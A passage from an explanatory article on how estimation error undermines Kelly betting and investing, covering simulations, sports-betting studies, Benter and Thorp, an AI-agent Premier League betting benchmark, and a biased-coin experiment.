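Shrinking the means toward their average across the funds raised growth from 28.2% to as much as 28.7%. When Ryan replaced the average with a fixed positive number, growth reached as much as 29.0%, so the improvement did not come from using the other funds' returns to estimate each mean. Any positive target made the portfolio hold more in funds that were mostly rising, and Ryan therefore left this step out of the final rule.

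### Useful variances and misleading means

Differences in variance between the funds were informative. When Ryan gave every fund the same volatility, growth in 2016–2021 fell by 6.6 percentage points a year. Growth was 27.7% when he divided the estimated mean by the variance, as Kelly's formula requires, and 25.2% when he divided it by the standard deviation. These results and the lower risk of shrunken minimum-variance portfolios support using past returns to estimate risk.

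In this period, however, every method Ryan tried for updating the volatility estimates faster lowered growth, typically by 1 to 3 percentage points, though most of these losses could have been due to chance. Because total exposure was almost always at the cap, a faster estimate could change only the mix of funds, and its extra noise probably outweighed the benefit. An investor without a cap would have lost much more from a slow estimate in 2022.

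The method closest to Kelly's original idea was among those that failed. Ryan added past forecast errors to the current forecast to get a distribution of possible returns, then chose the position that maximized the average logarithm of wealth over that distribution. This method accounts for fat tails and does not need the quadratic approximation, but it produced growth of only 15.3% a year, compared with 27.7% for the simple formula that uses a mean and a variance.

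The average of the past forecast errors caused most of the shortfall in growth. For the S&P 500 fund, this average over the previous 500 days was about 0.5% a month, compared with a typical forecast of 0.7%. For an oil fund, it was larger than the forecast. Adding these errors changed the estimated mean by an amount that was mostly noise. Removing the average error raised growth to 24.1%, still 3.6 points below the simple formula (95% interval 0.4 to 6.7 points).

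## Evidence from betting

The losses from estimation error are easier to see in betting than in investing. The odds fix the payoff in advance, so the bettor only has to estimate the probability of winning. Bookmakers' past odds are also on record, so researchers can replay thousands of bets. Evidence of an edge also builds up faster. A bettor with a 6% edge on even-money bets needs about 1,100 bets before the average gain reaches two standard errors. At ten bets a day, that takes less than four months, compared with 44 years for the stock investor in the running example.

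### What a small error costs

A bettor is offered even money and believes the chance of winning is 60%, when it is 55%. The bettor stakes 20% of wealth, twice the correct 10%. At the correct stake, wealth would grow by 0.5% a bet. At 20%, the growth rate is 0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8, which is almost zero. An error of five percentage points removes all the growth, and the bettor would need about 400 bets to detect it.

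Bookmakers make such errors more expensive by paying less than fair odds. If the odds on all the outcomes of a match imply probabilities that add up to 105.3%, the extra 5.3% is the bookmaker's margin. With that margin, a winning $1 bet on a match priced as even returns $1.90 instead of $2. For a bettor whose true chance of winning is 55%, the correct stake falls to 5% of wealth. A bettor who overestimates that chance as 60% stakes over 15%, three times the correct amount, and loses 0.4% of wealth per bet in the long run.

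Errors also determine which bets people make. Suppose that every match is 50–50, and that a bettor's estimates are right on average but typically miss by five points. At odds of 1.90, the bettor will find an attractive bet in about 60% of the matches and expect to gain 6% on a typical one, but will actually lose 5% on average. Michaud's error maximization is the same effect in the choice of assets.

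In real matches the true probability is different each time and nobody learns what it was, so researchers score forecasts by log loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. If a bookmaker takes no margin and gives an outcome probability q, it pays 1/q for each dollar bet on that outcome. A full Kelly bettor who gives the outcome probability p multiplies their wealth by p/q when it happens. Average log growth per bet is therefore the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's. Full Kelly loses money in the long run for anyone whose forecasts have a higher log loss than the bookmaker's, even when the bookmaker takes no margin.

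Fractional Kelly can still make a profit in that situation. For example, a team may have a true 55% chance of winning, which the bookmaker puts at 50% and the bettor at 62%. The bettor's estimate is further from the truth than the bookmaker's, and full Kelly loses 0.5% a bet. Half Kelly gains 0.5% a bet because it is equivalent to using full Kelly with a probability of 56%, the average of the two estimates.

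### Simulated races and tennis bets

Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, measured how much estimation error reduces a bettor's growth in simulated races. The bettor estimates each horse's chance with a logistic regression on ten facts about the horse. The simulated regressions are good ones, with all ten coefficients statistically significant. Metel calculated growth from the true probabilities, so luck in individual races does not affect the results. The table gives total log growth over 10,000 races of four types.

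| Betting rule | Total growth |
| --- | --- |
| Full Kelly, true probabilities | 27.5 |
| Full Kelly, estimated probabilities | 18.1 |
| Half Kelly, estimated probabilities | 13.3 |
| Full Kelly, probabilities averaged over the uncertainty | 18.5 |

Estimation error removed about a third of the attainable growth. Half Kelly made the result worse, which seems to contradict the case for smaller stakes but follows from how Metel generated the errors. He first drew the estimated coefficients and then drew the true ones at random around them, whereas in a real regression the estimates scatter around the truth. His bettor's estimates are therefore close to posterior means, and full Kelly is the right bet on a posterior mean, as the Bayesian objection to fractional Kelly holds. Halving the correct stake should reduce growth by a quarter, and in the simulation it reduced growth by 27%.

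The averaging rule in the last row helps because the regression overstates the chances of strong favourites. Its gain was largest, at 15%, in two-horse races where a winning $1 bet returned only $1.10, so only a horse with a chance of winning above 91% was worth backing. In the other types of race, the gain was below 1%. Metel also tried rules that guard against bad estimates. One maximized expected growth but required 90% confidence that growth would be positive, which reduced the total to 14.6.

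The simulated odds were the same for every horse in a race. A real betting public would have offered much lower odds on the favourites, leaving the bettor with a smaller edge and the same estimation errors.

In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale found that stakes smaller than full Kelly did better in both simulations and real tennis bets.

### Kelly and Markowitz in three sports

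Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on horse racing, basketball and football in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*. They compared Kelly stakes with a form of Markowitz's rule that chooses the bets with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio. Their probabilities came from existing forecasting models that had not been trained on these matches. They split each dataset in two, used the first part to choose settings such as the Kelly fraction, and tested the rules on the second.

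Uhrín and his co-authors replayed the test matches 1,000 times, each time in a new random order and with a random 10% left out. The next table shows median final wealth for a bettor who starts with 1. The percentages in brackets are the share of runs that ended in ruin, which they define as wealth ever falling below 0.01% of the starting sum.

| | Korean horse races | NBA basketball | Football leagues worldwide |
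| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of events | 2,700 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Margin in the odds | 20% | 3.8% | 3% |
| Winners picked by the model | 51.2% | 68% | 52.3% |
| Winners picked by the odds | 50.3% | 70% | 53.7% |
| Full Kelly | 4.11 (0.6%) | near 0 (100%) | near 0 (100%) |
| Full Markowitz | 3.92 (12.1%) | near 0 (100%) | near 0 (100%) |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 (0%) | 2.40 (0%) | 10.05 (0%) |
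| Fractional Markowitz | 3.28 (0.2%) | 1.24 (0%) | 9.90 (0%) |
| Worst-case Kelly | 2.97 (0%) | 1.39 (0%) | 6.20 (0%) |

Full Kelly had the highest median in horse racing, the one sport where the model was more accurate than the odds. In basketball and football the odds were more accurate, and full Kelly ruined the bettor in every run, as the log loss formula predicts. Fractional Kelly made money in both of these sports, probably because the model and the bookmaker made different errors and a mixture of the two was more accurate than either.

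The choice between Kelly and Markowitz mattered much less than the size of the stakes. With fractional stakes, Kelly did better in basketball and the two were almost equal in football. Informal rules did worst. One common rule is to stake a share of wealth equal to the gap between the bettor's probability and the bookmaker's, and on the horse races it led to ruin in 85% of runs.

Worst-case Kelly, which applies robust optimization to the estimated probabilities, earned the least of the Kelly rules that avoided ruin but was the safest. In football, its bankroll never fell below 28% of the starting sum in any run, while fractional Kelly's fell as low as 3%.

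The zeros in the ruin column are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because all 1,000 runs used mostly the same matches and the random order scattered any bad month or season across the whole record. The horse racing test assumed that the bettor could bet at the final odds without changing them. But on a Korean racecourse all bets go into a shared pool, so the final odds are known only after betting closes, and a large bet lowers its own payoff.

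### How professionals bet

William Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, took two precautions against errors in his model. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes the first, which was to combine the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. The second was to stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, to make his bets less sensitive to estimation error, as Grady, Parker and colleagues explain in *KellyBench* (2026). The effect of his bets on the odds also limited his stakes.

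The combination is another logistic regression. Horse i's final probability is proportional to

p_i^α × m_i^β,

where p_i is the model's probability, m_i is the public's, and the bettor estimates the weights α and β from past races. In a two-horse race where the model gives a horse 60% and the public 50%, equal weights of one half give 55%, which at even money leads to the same stake as half Kelly on the model alone.

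The fitted weights have an advantage over a fraction chosen by rule of thumb because they are based on how much the model added to the public's knowledge in past races. The public's bets can also reflect facts missing from the model, such as how a horse looked that morning. Benter's extra Kelly fraction only has to account for the errors that remain after blending and his own dislike of risk.

Using Benter's method, he and his partner Alan Woods had lost $120,000 by the end of their first Hong Kong season, in the summer of 1986. The Business Standard's *The gambler who cracked the horse-racing code* puts Benter's eventual winnings at close to a billion dollars.

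Thorp started with blackjack, where estimation error is small because a player who keeps track of the cards can calculate the edge on the next hand. Even so, Thorp usually bet less than the simple Kelly formula suggests, partly because a player has to make small bets on bad hands while waiting for good ones. In one of Thorp's examples, half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and half have 49%. The Kelly stake on a good hand is 2% of wealth if the player can sit out the bad hands, but only 1.2% if the player has to bet a third as much on them.

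Sports betting was closer to investing, because the edge came from a statistical model. In 1994 Thorp used a $50,000 bankroll to test a system developed by a young computer scientist. He used conservative estimates of the edge, because he considered overbetting much more costly than underbetting. In 101 days of betting, with five to fifteen bets a day, the system made $123,000, compared with the $89,000 that his estimates predicted.

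Thorp thought luck accounted for only part of the extra $34,000. The bets totaled about $2 million. If they had been 1,000 even-money bets of $2,000 each, the profit would have had a standard deviation of about $63,000. The extra $34,000 is therefore well within the range of chance and doesn't indicate whether the estimates were too low. The full $123,000 is about two standard deviations above zero, which is fairly good evidence that the system had an edge.

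Thorp's results are weaker evidence because we have heard of him through his successes. If 1,000 bettors with no edge placed the same bets at fair odds, about 26 would make at least $123,000 by luck, and those 26 would be much more likely than the others to write about their methods. Thorp's long record and Benter's record are too good to be plausibly explained by luck. But many people may have used the same precautions with worse models and lost money without publicizing it, so we can learn little from two famous successes about how well fractional Kelly works for a typical bettor.

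### AI agents in the Premier League

KellyBench is a betting test that includes failures as well as successes. Grady and colleagues built it to measure how well AI agents, language models that can write and run programs, make decisions over a long period. In results published in April 2026, each agent started with £220 and bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It received decades of match results, detailed player statistics and the odds for each matchday, and had to build its own forecasting model. Its score was the growth in the logarithm of its wealth.

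Grady and colleagues ran each of five AI models through the season five times. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column shows how much the log loss of the models' forecasts exceeded that of the odds on the bets they placed.

| AI model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Excess log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
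| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Less accurate forecasts lead to larger average losses. An excess log loss of 0.016 means a full Kelly bettor would lose roughly 1.6% of wealth per bet, even at fair odds. After the 115 bets that GPT-5.4 placed in an average run, such a bettor would have about 16% of the bankroll left. GPT-5.4 lost much less because it kept its stakes small.

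The agents often mistook errors in their forecasts for opportunities. On the first day of the season, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. In one run, the forecasting model that Claude Opus 4.6 had built gave Burnley a 40% chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5%. The agent bet £17 on Burnley and £11 on two other outcomes, and lost all of it. The £17 was a quarter of the Kelly stake, but even quarter Kelly is far too much when a forecast is this wrong. A bettor should have asked why the forecast was so far from the market odds.

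Promoted teams caused problems in most runs because the agents had little or no recent data on how those teams performed in the top division. Luton Town had last played there in 1992, before the Premier League records in the agents' data began. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for dealing with such teams. One Kimi K2.5 run used Sheffield United's win rate over thirty years to estimate an edge of 233% on the club, which was at the bottom of the table.

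Conditions also changed across the league. Matches averaged 3.28 goals that season, up from a historical average of 2.67, and fewer ended in draws than usual. Yet in seven runs the agent never refitted its forecasting model after the season began. Runs that adapted fully to new results lost 11% on average, while those that did not adapt at all lost 70%. Adapting may not account for the whole difference, because the stronger AI models were also the ones that adapted most.

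Some losses had nothing to do with estimates. In seven runs, the agent wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. In another case, Kimi K2.5 accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% also reduced returns. A bettor with no information loses, on average, about 5% of each stake to this margin. If GPT-5.4 had placed its 115 bets at random, each for 1.4% of the bankroll, it would have lost about 8%, almost exactly its actual average loss. The financial results alone are therefore not evidence that GPT-5.4 did worse than a random bettor with small stakes. But the margin cannot explain why the agents' forecasts were less accurate than the odds, or why three of the AI models lost more than half their money.

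The margin and estimation error are also hard to separate completely, because accurate forecasts would have let an agent avoid most of the margin. When no bet offers an edge after the margin, the Kelly stake is zero. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, but penny bets counted, so an agent without an edge could risk as little as £1.20 over all 120 matchdays. In one run, GPT-5.4 compared its log loss of 0.974 with the market's 0.971, concluded that it could not beat the odds, and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays.

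Grady and colleagues also gave the task to people. A specialist with two years' experience of football models spent a week on it and made 5.1% from 39 bets. The specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those bets, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%, and a standard statistical football model from 1997 lost 15.4%.

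Better methods would probably have helped the agents. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a checklist written by betting experts, which covers fractional Kelly and promoted teams among many other things, its average loss over three runs was only 0.7%. But all the runs used the same season, so repeated runs provide much less information than the same number of seasons would. The results also come from AI models of early 2026, and later models may do better.

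### Poor sizing when the probability is known

People can also bet badly when they have nothing to estimate. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at financial firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could keep up to $250, a limit they learned about only when they came close to it.

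This is the 60% bet from the first section, for which the Kelly stake is 20% of the current balance. Players had time for about 300 flips. In simulations by Haghani and Dewey, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of the balance had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went bust.

The players' main problem was how they bet, rather than their estimate of the probability. Three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards believed the coin really favoured heads by 60 to 40. Even so, 41 of the 61 players bet on tails at least once, and those who bet on tails frequently tended to do it after a run of heads. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Such a bet has a 40% chance of ruin on heads and 60% on tails, so these bets could account for about half of the players who went bust.

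The average stake was a sensible 15% of the balance, but players varied their stakes erratically, and some doubled their bets after losing. If a player stakes 15% every time, the balance grows at 1.9% a flip. If the player alternates between staking nothing and staking 30%, the average stake is the same, but the balance grows at only 0.7% a flip. Noisy estimates lower a Kelly investor's growth in the same way, by making positions vary.
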